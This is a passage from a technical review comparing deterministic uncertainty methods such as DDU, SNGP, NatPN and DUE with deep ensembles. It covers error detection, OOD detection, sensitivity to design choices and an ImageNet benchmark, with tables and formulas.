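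Ignoring the predicted probabilities is the better explanation for DDU's position below the softmax baseline, but it can't be the only one. MIR and DCU also fit Gaussians to the features and ignore the probabilities, yet they score about 0.12 higher than DDU on CIFAR-10-C. The scoring formula doesn't explain this gap. According to the appendix, the team scored DDU by its most likely Gaussian and MIR by the combined density, but with ten equally common classes the two log densities can differ by at most log 10, or 2.3. The remaining possible causes are the features themselves and the reimplementation. There is also little positive evidence that ignoring the probabilities lowers the score, since SNGP was the only DUM in the test that derives its uncertainty from its predictions.

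### Does DDU need to rank errors by density?

DDU could be defended against these criticisms on the grounds that it uses density only to flag unfamiliar inputs and relies on softmax entropy to measure ambiguity in familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues had themselves pointed out in 2021 that ambiguous and clear familiar images have overlapping densities. On this view, Postels and colleagues tested density on a task that DDU assigns to softmax entropy.

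The reply is partly convincing for clean and mildly damaged images. DDU's density check flags few familiar inputs, so its complete rule would rank nearly all of them by softmax entropy. DDU's classifier is an ordinary one apart from spectral normalisation, so its entropy should score about the same as the softmax baseline, or roughly 0.78 on CIFAR-10-C instead of 0.673. DDU would then no longer lose to the baseline, but it would still trail SNGP at 0.833 and the ensemble at 0.850.

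The reply is weaker for severe shifts. If nearly every pixel of a night scene falls below the density threshold, DDU flags those pixels and ignores their softmax entropy. The user can then rank them only by density, which was worse than chance on CARLA-C. One could combine the two scores in another way, but Postels and colleagues did not test any combination.

Mutual information also aims to measure only epistemic uncertainty and isn't designed to find ambiguous images, yet it ranked the ensemble's errors well. This is probably because it is computed from the members' predictions, and members tend to disagree about images near a boundary between classes.

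DDU's inventors have also claimed that density finds errors. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) first reported the Pascal VOC test in which DDU beat a three-member ensemble. The test's three measures all assess how certainty relates to correctness, so the inventors can't say that density was never meant to find errors, although they tested it on undamaged images.

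Their measures are also less strict than AUROC. Each needs a threshold that divides pixels into certain and uncertain ones, and DDU scored better at most thresholds. But density and entropy have no common scale, so at a given threshold one method may classify far more pixels as certain than another. A method that classifies fewer pixels as certain will usually be right about a larger share of them.

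### Later tests on driving images

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) later repeated the error-detection test on images of real roads. They trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and tested them on labelled images from London, the New Forest and Scotland. The shift increases in that order, and a network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 57%, 54% and 39% of the pixels correctly. The density method they call "DUM" is DDU. These are the AUROCs for error detection:

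| Score | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.727 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble (5), predictive entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Ensemble (5), mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| DDU, density | 0.483 | 0.565 | 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.620 | 0.605 | 0.607 |
| Distance to class prototypes | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |

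DDU performs close to chance in all three places. The study has five more combinations of training and test data, and across all eight, DDU's AUROC ranges from 0.398 to 0.565. The AUROC of the ensemble's predictive entropy is at least 0.08 higher in every combination. A different team wrote a separate implementation for this study, so the flaws in the 2022 reimplementation can't be the only reason DDU ranks errors poorly under shift.

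Ensembles did not do consistently well either. A single network's softmax confidence beat the five-member ensemble in all three places in the table and in four of the eight combinations overall. This comparison may be uneven, because the single network was not just a member of the ensemble but shared its weights with a version of the team's own method. Ten members did no better than five in most cases. On WildDash, a more varied set of driving images from around the world, the ensemble's predictive entropy did better than every other existing method tested, with an AUROC of 0.803.

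As an ensemble score, predictive entropy matched or beat mutual information in every comparison between ensembles of the same size, by up to 0.14. Postels and colleagues used only mutual information, so their figures probably understate how well an ensemble can rank its errors.

The last two rows of the table help test the claim that features are a poor guide to errors. Both scores measure distances between features in the same network, with the same weights. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't affect the predicted label. In the prototype method, each class has a prototype, the average direction of its features, and the network assigns each pixel to the class with the nearest prototype. The distance to that prototype is the uncertainty score, and it ranks errors much better than the Mahalanobis distance does, and better than the ensemble. The two scores also measure distance differently, which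 may explain part of the gap between them, but the result suggests that a feature-based score can find errors if the same distances also decide the prediction.

Williams and colleagues then trained the prototype network further on unlabelled images from each test area, which raised the AUROC to 0.895 in London, 0.880 in the New Forest and 0.776 in Scotland. The comparison with the ensembles is uneven because they had no access to those images, but the prototype method needs only one pass through one network.

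LDU estimates uncertainty more directly, by training a small extra network to predict the main network's loss from a comparison of the image's features with a set of learned prototypes. When its inventors tested it on Cityscapes-C, LDU had a lower ECE than a deep ensemble on clean images (0.089 against 0.114) and at all five levels of damage, though by only 0.002 at the highest level. The ensemble segmented the images slightly better at every level but one.

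The same paper also tests OOD detection on MUAD, a synthetic driving dataset with unknown objects and bad weather. MIR's AUROC was 0.622 in good weather and 0.447 in the worst weather, compared with 0.871 and 0.610 for the ensemble. Feature density seems to have collapsed under shift again, but MIR was at a disadvantage in this test. Its segmentation scores are identical to those of a spectrally normalised baseline, so the researchers apparently used that network for MIR. MIR doesn't need spectral normalisation, which had cut the network's mIoU from 69% to 54%. *MUAD* (2022), which introduced the dataset, found that deep ensembles did better than dropout and the softmax baseline on segmentation, but it did not compare them with any DUM.

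## How much design choices move the results

One setting can ruin a DUM before anyone evaluates its uncertainty, as spectral normalisation did in the MUAD driving test. Liu and colleagues list seven settings for SNGP: two for spectral normalisation, three for the Gaussian process layer and two for its covariance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial for engineers, lists the extra settings as a drawback of deterministic methods. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that methods relying on one network can become very sensitive to its architecture, training procedure and training data. If so, a comparison between a DUM and an ensemble partly measures how well the DUM was tuned.

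### Regularisation strength on rotated digits

Postels and colleagues trained DUQ, DDU, SNGP and MIR on MNIST digits, varying the strength of the regularisation meant to prevent feature collapse. They then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in 20-degree steps and computed the rAULC, their measure of error detection, over all the rotations together. If a DUM's uncertainty is useful because the method prevents collapse, stronger regularisation should go with a higher rAULC.

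The table gives the correlations, the values searched, and the value with the lowest validation loss. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's compares only the rank orders.

| Method | Setting | Stronger when the setting is | Values searched | Chosen | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Weight of the gradient penalty | larger | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
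| DDU | Bound c in spectral normalisation | smaller | 1 to 15 | 6 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Bound c in spectral normalisation | smaller | 1 to 15 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Weight of the reconstruction loss | larger | 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The results for DUQ and MIR are easy to interpret because a larger weight means stronger regularisation. MIR detected errors better at higher reconstruction weights, while DUQ detected them worse at higher gradient penalties. The best penalty for DUQ was zero, as on CIFAR-10.

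The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous. Postels and colleagues say they correlated the rAULC with regularisation strength, but not whether they reversed the sign for these two methods, in which a smaller c is stronger. If they did, stronger normalisation helped SNGP and hurt DDU; if they correlated the rAULC with c itself, it did the opposite. (One formula in their appendix divides the weights by c, which would make a larger c stronger, but this conflicts with their figure captions.) On either reading, the same constraint had opposite associations in the two methods, which weakens the case that it improves uncertainty estimates in general.

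Postels and colleagues conclude that the strength of distance-based regularisation does not correlate strongly with the quality of the uncertainty. That is fair for DDU, but DUQ's −0.83 is a strong correlation in the wrong direction. The experiment is also a poor test of spectral normalisation. The network was a plain stack of three 100-unit hidden layers, and the paper mentions no residual connections, which spectral normalisation needs to prevent collapse. The correlations also don't show how much the rAULC changed, so even a near-perfect one could reflect a trivial improvement. Finally, a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so no uncertainty score could be expected to catch the error when a network reads it as a 9.

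MIR's result suggests that choosing settings by validation loss can hide how well a method could perform. Its rAULC rose almost steadily with the reconstruction weight, yet the search selected a weight of 1 from values up to 100. If the same happens on photographs, MIR's mediocre error detection in the main comparison is partly due to how the team tuned it.

### NatPN and DUE

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) is a broader study of this kind on two DUMs. It did not include an ensemble, so its results show how much a DUM's scores can change but not whether a well-tuned DUM would beat an ensemble.

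One of the two is NatPN, the natural posterior network, which Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, developed from PostNet. It treats each prediction as if it rested on a number of imaginary observations. An encoder turns the image into features z, a linear layer turns z into class probabilities p_net, and a normalising flow estimates the feature density q(z). The number of imaginary observations, called the *evidence*, is n = B · q(z), where B is a constant. NatPN then mixes the network's prediction with an even spread over the K classes, which has a fixed weight n₀:

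p = (n₀ · 1/K + n · p_net) / (n₀ + n)

The 2021 paper sets n₀ to K, which is 10 on CIFAR-10. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the final probability is 0.82 with evidence of 90, 0.5 with evidence of 10, and 0.1 with no evidence. A density has to integrate to one, so raising it around the training images lowers it elsewhere. The 2021 paper proves, under mild conditions, that the evidence goes to zero as one scales up almost any input. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for ordinary ReLU networks. NatPN uses the evidence to score epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of p to score predictive uncertainty.

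The other method is DUE, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in their paper on feature collapse. Like SNGP, it puts a Gaussian process on top of a spectrally normalised network, but it replaces random Fourier features with a small set of learned *inducing points*, artificial examples in feature space that represent the whole training set. With m inducing points and N training examples, this reduces the computation for the matrix inversion from the order of N³ to m²N. DUE avoids random features because, given enough training data, their uncertainty shrinks even in regions without any data. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty far from the training data was suitably high with 1,000 training points but low in the same region with a million, while DUE's stayed about the same.

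DUE and NatPN both came fairly close to ensembles in their inventors' tests. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DUE detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.967 for an ensemble of five and 0.932 for an ordinary network. NatPN had a Brier score of 0.200 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.173 for an ensemble (lower is better).

Changing the number of inducing points from 10 to 1,000 barely affected DUE's accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10. Researchers have not agreed on a bound for spectral normalisation. DUE's inventors used 3, the lowest value that preserved accuracy, while Charpentier and colleagues settled on 4 and Postels and colleagues on 9 for CIFAR-10. These bounds are not comparable with SNGP's 6, because DUE also constrains the batch normalisation layers and SNGP does not. Those layers rescale features during training and, in ordinary trained networks, can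 stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.

### Training and pretraining

Charpentier and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-100. They averaged the AUROC for OOD detection over five sets: house numbers, STL10, photographs of celebrities, microscope slides of tissue (Camelyon), and house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range. Nearly every version scored 1.0 on the last set, which shrinks the differences between the averages. All the sets except STL10 are far-OOD, so the study has little bearing on near-OOD detection.

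The table shows some of the largest and smallest changes. The OOD score is the evidence for NatPN and the predictive entropy for DUE.

| Change | Method | Brier score | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple flow → more flexible flow | NatPN | 0.523 → 0.434 | 0.510 → 0.729 |
| Separate training → joint training | NatPN | 0.422 → 0.411 | 0.535 → 0.639 |
| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 → ImageNet | NatPN | 0.343 → 0.237 | 0.769 → 0.891 |
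| Pretraining on CIFAR-100 → ImageNet | DUE | 0.369 → 0.281 | 0.817 → 0.902 |
| ResNet-18 → Swin transformer | NatPN | 0.337 → 0.185 | 0.818 → 0.902 |
| ResNet-18 → Swin transformer | DUE | 0.366 → 0.232 | 0.880 → 0.899 |
| Worst → best of five kernels | DUE | 0.431 → 0.412 | 0.757 → 0.762 |

The type of flow made the biggest difference to OOD detection. With a radial flow, one of the two types considered in the original NatPN paper, the evidence was no better than guessing at detecting OOD inputs. A neural spline flow raised the AUROC by 0.219 but accuracy by only half a percentage point. PostNet also uses radial flows, so its results in the comparison by Postels and colleagues may understate how well the approach can work.

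Joint training, which updates the encoder and the uncertainty layers together, gave NatPN a higher epistemic AUROC than training the uncertainty layers on a frozen encoder. Resetting the encoder's last layer before joint training raised it further, to 0.690. Charpentier and colleagues recommend joint training for DUMs in general, but the OOD results that support this come from NatPN. DUE scored 0.747 with joint training and 0.748 with separate training. The AUROC for NatPN's predictive entropy also barely changed, at 0.752 and 0.751. With separate training, using NatPN's evidence as the score instead of its predictive entropy would have lowered AUROC by more than 0.2.

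The *learning rate sets* how large a step each training update takes. Charpentier and colleagues found that giving the encoder and the uncertainty layers different learning rates improved both DUE and NatPN, most clearly DUE. However, their table and text disagree about the settings used for CIFAR. The table gives DUE equal rates and gives NatPN a rate 500 times higher for the uncertainty layers than for the encoder, while the text reverses the two methods. In either version, one method ended up with equal rates, even though different rates had improved both. They also used house numbers as the OOD data when comparing learning rates, then included house numbers in the later averages, so the tuning may have raised those averages slightly.

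The effect of pretraining varied with the dataset and the method. With a ResNet-50, NatPN's epistemic OOD score was 0.769 after pretraining on CIFAR-100, 0.858 with no pretraining and 0.891 after pretraining on ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's advantage over CIFAR-100 in OOD detection therefore comes from the weakness of the CIFAR-100 version. The version without pretraining may have done so well because it had 200 epochs of joint training instead of 20. Pretraining on ImageNet also cut NatPN's Brier score by almost a third compared with pretraining on CIFAR-100. Pretraining on either dataset improved DUE's accuracy, from 72.4% to 76.4% with CIFAR-100 and 82.4% with ImageNet, although DUE was introduced as a method that needs no pretraining.

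The average also obscures opposite effects on different datasets. ImageNet pretraining raised NatPN's score from 0.657 to 0.920 on house numbers and from 0.661 to 0.908 on STL10, but lowered it from 0.762 to 0.648 on celebrity photographs. The STL10 result is hard to interpret because STL10's images were drawn from ImageNet, so the pretrained encoder may already have seen some of these supposedly unfamiliar pictures.

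### The encoder and its features

Larger and newer encoders gave much better Brier scores. NatPN's fell from 0.337 with a ResNet-18 to 0.171 with EfficientNetV2, a recent convolutional network. Much of this improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 80.3% to 88.4% and would also benefit an ensemble of EfficientNets. OOD detection improved less, especially for DUE. Swin was the only encoder that did not score perfectly on the house numbers with extreme pixel values, which should be the easiest test.

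The number of features matters most for methods that estimate a density. More features improved accuracy on familiar and shifted images, particularly for NatPN, but too many made its training numerically unstable on the tissue slides and worsened OOD detection. Postels and colleagues found that PostNet trains stably only with about ten features or fewer, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100.

A further choice is which layer to take the features from. DDU uses the last one before the output. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a better layer in networks that had already been trained. For each layer they computed the share of the features' variance that lies within classes:

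collapse measure = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A value near 0 means that all the images of a class have nearly the same features. Jimenez and Katzfuss treated a layer as collapsed if its value was below 0.2. Among the remaining layers, they chose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class centre gave the highest accuracy, which requires no OOD data.

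In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation postponed the collapse to the final layer. Without it the collapse came earlier, but some layers before that point were already accurate enough to use. On Dirty-MNIST against pictures of clothes, switching layers raised VGG-16's density AUROC from 0.93 to 1.0. The VGG-16 reversal in the DDU experiments may therefore be due more to DDU's choice of layer than to VGG-16 itself. A ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.99 with the ordinary last layer, with spectral normalisation and with an earlier layer. But spectral normalisation made its entropy worse at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, lowering the AUROC for that task from 0.97 to 0.84.

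### OOD detection against accuracy under shift

Charpentier and colleagues also compared three versions of each encoder: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. In two-dimensional toy data, the residual connections contributed most to preventing collapse, and loosening the spectral bound made the network behave like the one with residual connections alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, combining the two could improve OOD detection. On CIFAR-100 and the tissue slides, the combination brought no significant improvement and lowered accuracy on shifted images.

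The coloured digits in the MNIST experiments show why the two goals conflict. A network trained on grey digits doesn't need colour to classify them and can discard it. If it does, it will classify a coloured 7 correctly but can't detect that the colour is new. The NatPN paper acknowledged in 2021 that a model trained to classify shapes will probably miss a change of colour. A constraint against feature collapse forces the network to keep colour in its features. The density can then flag the coloured 7, but the classifier is more likely to get it wrong because it wasn't trained on coloured digits.

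Charpentier and colleagues used the coloured digits in both tests, once as OOD images to detect and once as shifted images to classify, so some trade-off between detecting them and classifying them accurately was close to inevitable. Lower classification accuracy on those images is acceptable in a system that hands every flagged image to a person, but not in one that must always answer.

The evidence on photographs is thinner. The CIFAR results for accuracy under shift cover only the mildest of the five levels of corruption. In the SNGP ablation, the loose bound of 6 did not reduce accuracy on corrupted images. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) varied the lower and upper bounds on distances separately, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and found only modest trade-offs between accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. It also suggests that overly tight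 bounds hurt both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. A moderate constraint probably does little harm on photographs, but it may not help much either.

Adding a reconstruction loss, as MIR does, did not prevent collapse even on the toy data, where the features still fell onto a line. It helped a little on MNIST but not on CIFAR. This seems to contradict MIR's strong correlation on rotated digits, but that experiment measured error detection and used a different density model.

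### The prior

Charpentier and colleagues found that the prior (what the model assumes before seeing any data) had little effect on the uncertainty in NatPN and DUE, although it has a large effect in many Bayesian networks. Changing DUE's kernel, the function that measures similarity between features, moved the OOD score by less than 0.01 on both CIFAR-100 and the tissue slides. In NatPN, changing the weight n₀ or the strength of a loss term that favours high-entropy predictions did not consistently improve results. Making the entropy term too strong worsened them, and more so when 10% of the training labels were random than when 20% were, presumably because cautious predictions suit noisy labels.

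DUE learns its kernel's amplitude and length scale during training, so the experiment varied only the kernel's shape. The result is therefore consistent with the finding that SNGP's calibration depends heavily on its kernel amplitude.

### Are the swings larger than the gaps?

For OOD detection, the effects of design choices are often larger than the gap between deterministic methods and ensembles. DDU and small ensembles differed by less than 0.01 in seventeen of the twenty CIFAR comparisons, while changing NatPN's flow moved its score by 0.219. DUE trailed its ensemble by 0.009 but gained 0.085 from better pretraining. A careless implementation could easily put a deterministic method far behind an ensemble it would otherwise match.

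The problem is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. The largest swing starts from a setting that performs at chance, which nobody who checked it would deploy. The networks were also trained on CIFAR-100, where OOD scores are lower and can vary more than on CIFAR-10. Better encoders and more pretraining data are also not specific to DUMs. Among the choices that don't arise with ensembles, NatPN is very sensitive to design, while DUE is very sensitive only to its learning rates. The survey's warning about single-network methods therefore applies better to density estimators with a learned flow than to Gaussian process layers.

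Tuning is also a less convincing explanation for why feature densities detect errors poorly. DDU trailed the ensemble by 0.177 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which is within the range of NatPN's swings. But Charpentier and colleagues did not measure error detection, so their results are not evidence that better settings would close that gap.

Ensembles also require choosing the number of members and whether to score inputs by predictive entropy or mutual information. The choice of score changed the AUROC by up to 0.14 in the driving tests. Pretraining is harder to use with ensembles than with DUMs. According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, ensembles need diverse starting weights and get worse when all the members start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining on ImageNet gave DUE its best results, so someone who starts from a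 single pretrained network has a reason to prefer a DUM, though comparisons between models trained from scratch cannot show it.

The usual way of training ensembles can also be improved. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) varied the members' training settings as well as their random starts, and this improved on ordinary deep ensembles with four kinds of network. Unlike a DUM, however, an ensemble works tolerably without a search over settings. Postels and colleagues trained their ensemble members with the same settings as the softmax baseline, but tried eleven spectral bounds for SNGP on MNIST. Eleven training runs are more than a ten-member ensemble needs, although the DUM still saves computation on every prediction.

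## Eighteen methods on ImageNet

Most of the comparisons so far used small photographs, and each team tuned its methods differently. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested far more methods under common conditions. They reimplemented nineteen and ran eighteen on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. None of the three researchers helped develop SNGP or DDU.

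The team trained each method for another 50 epochs, starting from the same ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They searched for good settings for each method and ran the best ones with five random seeds. An ordinary network trained this way classified 78.5% of the test images correctly. The whole benchmark took the equivalent of a year and a half of computing on a single graphics card.

Starting from the same pretrained weights makes the comparison cleaner, but it probably weakens the deep ensemble, because its five members then differ only through the randomness of later training. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ensemble did considerably better on CIFAR-10, where they trained the members from scratch.

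The search for settings was also biased, because it chose those that gave the best error detection on held-out images, even for methods used mainly for OOD detection.

### Fourteen ways to score an ensemble

An ensemble can turn its members' predictions into an uncertainty score in many ways. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen, including predictive entropy, mutual information, the highest averaged probability and the variance of the members' logits, and reported the best one for each task. They did the same for SNGP, because it produces a distribution over possible predictions. DDU had to use its density for OOD detection but could use its best score elsewhere. This put DDU at a disadvantage in OOD detection, because ensembles and SNGP could use the best of up to fourteen scores.

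The benchmark also includes *shallow ensembles*, which are single networks with several output layers, called heads, that all take the same features as input. A single pass gives one prediction per head, and the method averages these predictions as a deep ensemble would. A shallow ensemble fits the definition of a DUM used here, though it gets its uncertainty from several predictions instead of from distance or density. On ImageNet it took 0.065 seconds per batch, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary network and 0.482 for the deep ensemble.

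The paper presents most of its scores as bar charts. Its first version, from February 2024, also ranked the methods but did not yet include DDU. Each pair in the table below gives a method's rank on ImageNet, out of 11, then its rank on CIFAR-10, out of 12. The ECE ranks are for ImageNet only, out of 9. Some methods with neighbouring ranks have nearly equal scores.

| Method | Error detection | Selective prediction | OOD detection | ECE |
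|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 4 |
| Dropout | 1 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 11 | 3 |
| Shallow ensemble | 3 / 8 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 9 | 5 |
| SNGP | 5 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 1 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 4 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis | 11 / 12 | 11 / 12 | 1 / 1 | – |
| Softmax baseline | 6 / 5 | 3 / 7 | 9 / 6 | 7 |

SNGP and the version without spectral normalisation never rank more than two places apart. SNGP's inventors also found in their ablations that spectral normalisation made little difference on photographs.

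### Detecting damaged photographs

To test OOD detection, the team mixed clean ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted ones. They used every corruption type in the standard set at severity level two of five, which lowered accuracy by 27%.

DDU came last of the eighteen methods, with an AUROC of 0.675. In the first version of the paper, the softmax baseline scored 0.674 and the three best methods scored at least 0.728. The experiments changed between versions, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that DDU was not far behind an ordinary network.

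Mahalanobis won, and the way it works explains much of its success. Earlier uses of Mahalanobis distance in the SNGP and driving studies measured how far an image's features are from a class centre. The full method does this at several layers of the network. For layer ℓ, with features f_ℓ(x), class centres μ_ℓ,c and one covariance matrix Σ_ℓ shared by all classes, it computes

K_ℓ(x) = max_c [ −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_ℓ,c) ]

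This is zero for an image exactly at a class centre and increasingly negative for images further away. The method then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises K_ℓ:

x̂_ℓ = x + ε · sign(∇K_ℓ(x))

This step is meant to widen the gap between familiar and OOD images. Finally, the method combines the layers into one score, Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · K_ℓ(x̂_ℓ). It finds the weights w_ℓ by training a small classifier to separate familiar images from OOD examples.

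The OOD examples used to prepare Mahalanobis in this benchmark had the same severity of damage as the test images, whereas DDU, as Mukhoti and colleagues stress, needs no OOD data for training or tuning. Mahalanobis lost its advantage when the damage changed. The shallow and deep ensembles both overtook it at severity three and remained the two best methods at severities four and five, by which point Mahalanobis had fallen below the softmax baseline. Either ensemble would be a better choice for someone who doesn't know in advance what kind of damage to expect.

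Besides using no OOD data, DDU skips Mahalanobis's change to the pixels, uses only the last layer before the output, and fits a separate covariance matrix for each class. Any of these last three differences could have hurt it. Training makes the last layer less sensitive to blur and noise, so earlier layers may show damage more clearly. The separate matrices are a particular problem on ImageNet because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but each class has only about 1,300 training images. As a result, none of the thousand matrices can be inverted without some correction. Mahalanobis estimates its shared matrix from more than a million images.

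These matrices also take time to evaluate. DDU needed 2.39 seconds per batch on ImageNet, five times as long as the deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of a thousand, it was faster than the ensemble. A better implementation might well reduce the gap, but a DUM can spend more time on other computations than on its single pass through the network.

The result also conflicts with the ImageNet-O test, in which DDU beat ensembles of three with the same type of network. ImageNet-O contains only images to which a softmax classifier wrongly gave high confidence, while the corrupted photographs were not selected this way. This supports the suspicion that ImageNet-O favors density scores. However, ImageNet-O shows unknown objects and the corrupted photographs show familiar ones, which could also explain the conflict.

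### Whether a blurred photograph is OOD

A slightly blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, so by the definitions used here the test measures detection of distribution shift. Mucsányi and colleagues use it as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that the network has less experience with damaged images and makes more mistakes on them. DDU's inventors had evaluated it on a similar task, testing how well its density separated corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones.

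The test penalises a network for being robust. If the network recognises a blurred cat as easily as a sharp one, its uncertainty should be equally low for both, and an AUROC of 0.5 would be the right result.

A short calculation shows how far this test is from detecting mistakes. Suppose that a score is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. It would be a perfect error detector. On this test, its AUROC would be

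AUROC = 0.5 + (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / 2

Even if the 27% drop is in percentage points, the result is only 0.635. A score that perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones but carried no other information would therefore have done worse than DDU and finished last. DDU's poor result is evidence that its density is weak at detecting mild damage to images, but not that it would miss unknown objects, which the benchmark did not include.

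### Error detection

On clean ImageNet images, most methods detected errors about as well as the softmax baseline, with AUROCs within 0.014 of it. Mahalanobis was far worse than the others, as expected of a score built to detect OOD images.

This is a much smaller spread than Postels and colleagues found on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the ensemble beat the baseline by 0.068 and DDU trailed it by 0.109. One reason is that Mucsányi and colleagues used whichever score worked best for DDU instead of always using density. The candidates included softmax entropy, which DDU's inventors recommend for familiar inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues also tested on clean images, while Postels and colleagues pooled clean and corrupted ones. Pooling helps a score that only detects corruption, and for this reason Mahalanobis improved at error detection when Mucsányi and colleagues added corrupted images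 to the test.

PostNet and evidential deep learning (EDL) were both considerably better than the other methods at detecting their own errors. PostNet is the DUM that learns a density for each class, and EDL trains a network to output the amount of evidence for each class. Both were also less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the team required similar accuracy.

Lower accuracy can raise the AUROC for error detection. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and its uncertainty separates the 20 errors from the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.85. A second classifier makes the same 20 errors and 10 more, and it is more uncertain about those 10 than about any image it gets right. If nothing else changes, its AUROC is (20 × 0.85 + 10 × 1) / 30, or 0.90. The second classifier scores higher because its extra errors are easy to detect. Error detection is therefore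 hard to compare between two methods unless their accuracies are close.

### Why accuracy dominates selective prediction

For selective prediction, the team computed the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the average accuracy over all coverage levels. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, and most were within 0.03 of one another. In the first version of the paper, only dropout and the deep ensemble beat the softmax baseline.

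The area depends heavily on how accurate the classifier is before it rejects anything. If a is the overall accuracy, a random order gives an area of about a, because each subset is as accurate as the whole. A perfect order keeps accuracy at 1 until the right answers run out, and its area is

a · (1 − ln a)

With an accuracy of 0.785, the area therefore ranges from 0.785 for a random order to 0.975 for a perfect one, and 0.91 is about two-thirds of the way up. With an accuracy of 0.96, typical of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it ranges only from 0.960 to 0.999. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.99 on CIFAR-10, but even random rejection would give about 0.96.

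The area rises with accuracy, which favours deep ensembles because averaging makes them more accurate. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which introduced a software library for uncertainty methods, trained three vision transformers on ImageNet and compared one of them with an ensemble of all three. The single network classified 80.67% of the images correctly, and the ensemble 82.19%. If both ranked their answers equally well, 70% of the way from a random order to a perfect one, the area would be 0.928 for the single network and 0.935 for the ensemble. The ensemble would gain 0.007 from accuracy alone, about a quarter of the 0.03 band that contains most methods.

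That gain benefits users, since fewer of the accepted answers are wrong, but it isn't evidence of better uncertainty estimates. The rAULC and the excess area under the risk–coverage curve are both meant to remove the effect of accuracy. The second does so by subtracting the best area that the classifier could have achieved. The deep ensemble was best by both measures on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the two measures ranked the methods quite differently, with PostNet and SNGP among the clearest examples. There is no single way to correct for accuracy, and the choice of correction can determine which method ranks first.

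Mucsányi and colleagues call selective prediction saturated, meaning that nearly all methods score about equally well, but the problem is not solved. The first version of their paper suggested that rejecting a tiny set of images is enough for high accuracy. This can't be right for ImageNet, because a network with 78.5% accuracy would have to reject at least 17% of the images to reach 95%, even with a perfect uncertainty score.

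Selective prediction on ImageNet could improve a lot, but none of the methods in the benchmark has achieved much of that improvement. After temperature scaling, the ensemble in *Torch-Uncertainty* could answer 67.9% of the images while keeping its error rate at 5%. With a perfect uncertainty score, the same classifier could have answered 86.5%. When the ensemble answered 80% of the images, 8.49% of its answers were wrong. A perfect score would have avoided these errors, because the ensemble classified at least 80% of all the images correctly.

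### Calibration

The methods ranked differently on ECE than on error detection. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which here estimates uncertainty about the last layer's weights, were no better than the softmax baseline at detecting errors but had a much lower ECE. Temperature scaling hardly changes how an ordinary network's predictions rank by confidence, so it can do little more than correct their overall level of confidence. Both methods use held-out data to make this correction. In the first version of the paper, which did not test temperature scaling, SNGP had the best ECE on ImageNet and the deep ensemble came fourth.

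Calibration also remained good when the ImageNet photographs were slightly damaged, and EDL and the shallow ensemble even became better calibrated. This can happen to any network that is underconfident on clean images. If it is right 78% of the time with a mean confidence of 70%, and damage lowers those figures to 70% and 67%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 3. The network has not become better at judging damaged images, because the gap shrank only when its accuracy fell closer to a confidence that had been too low.

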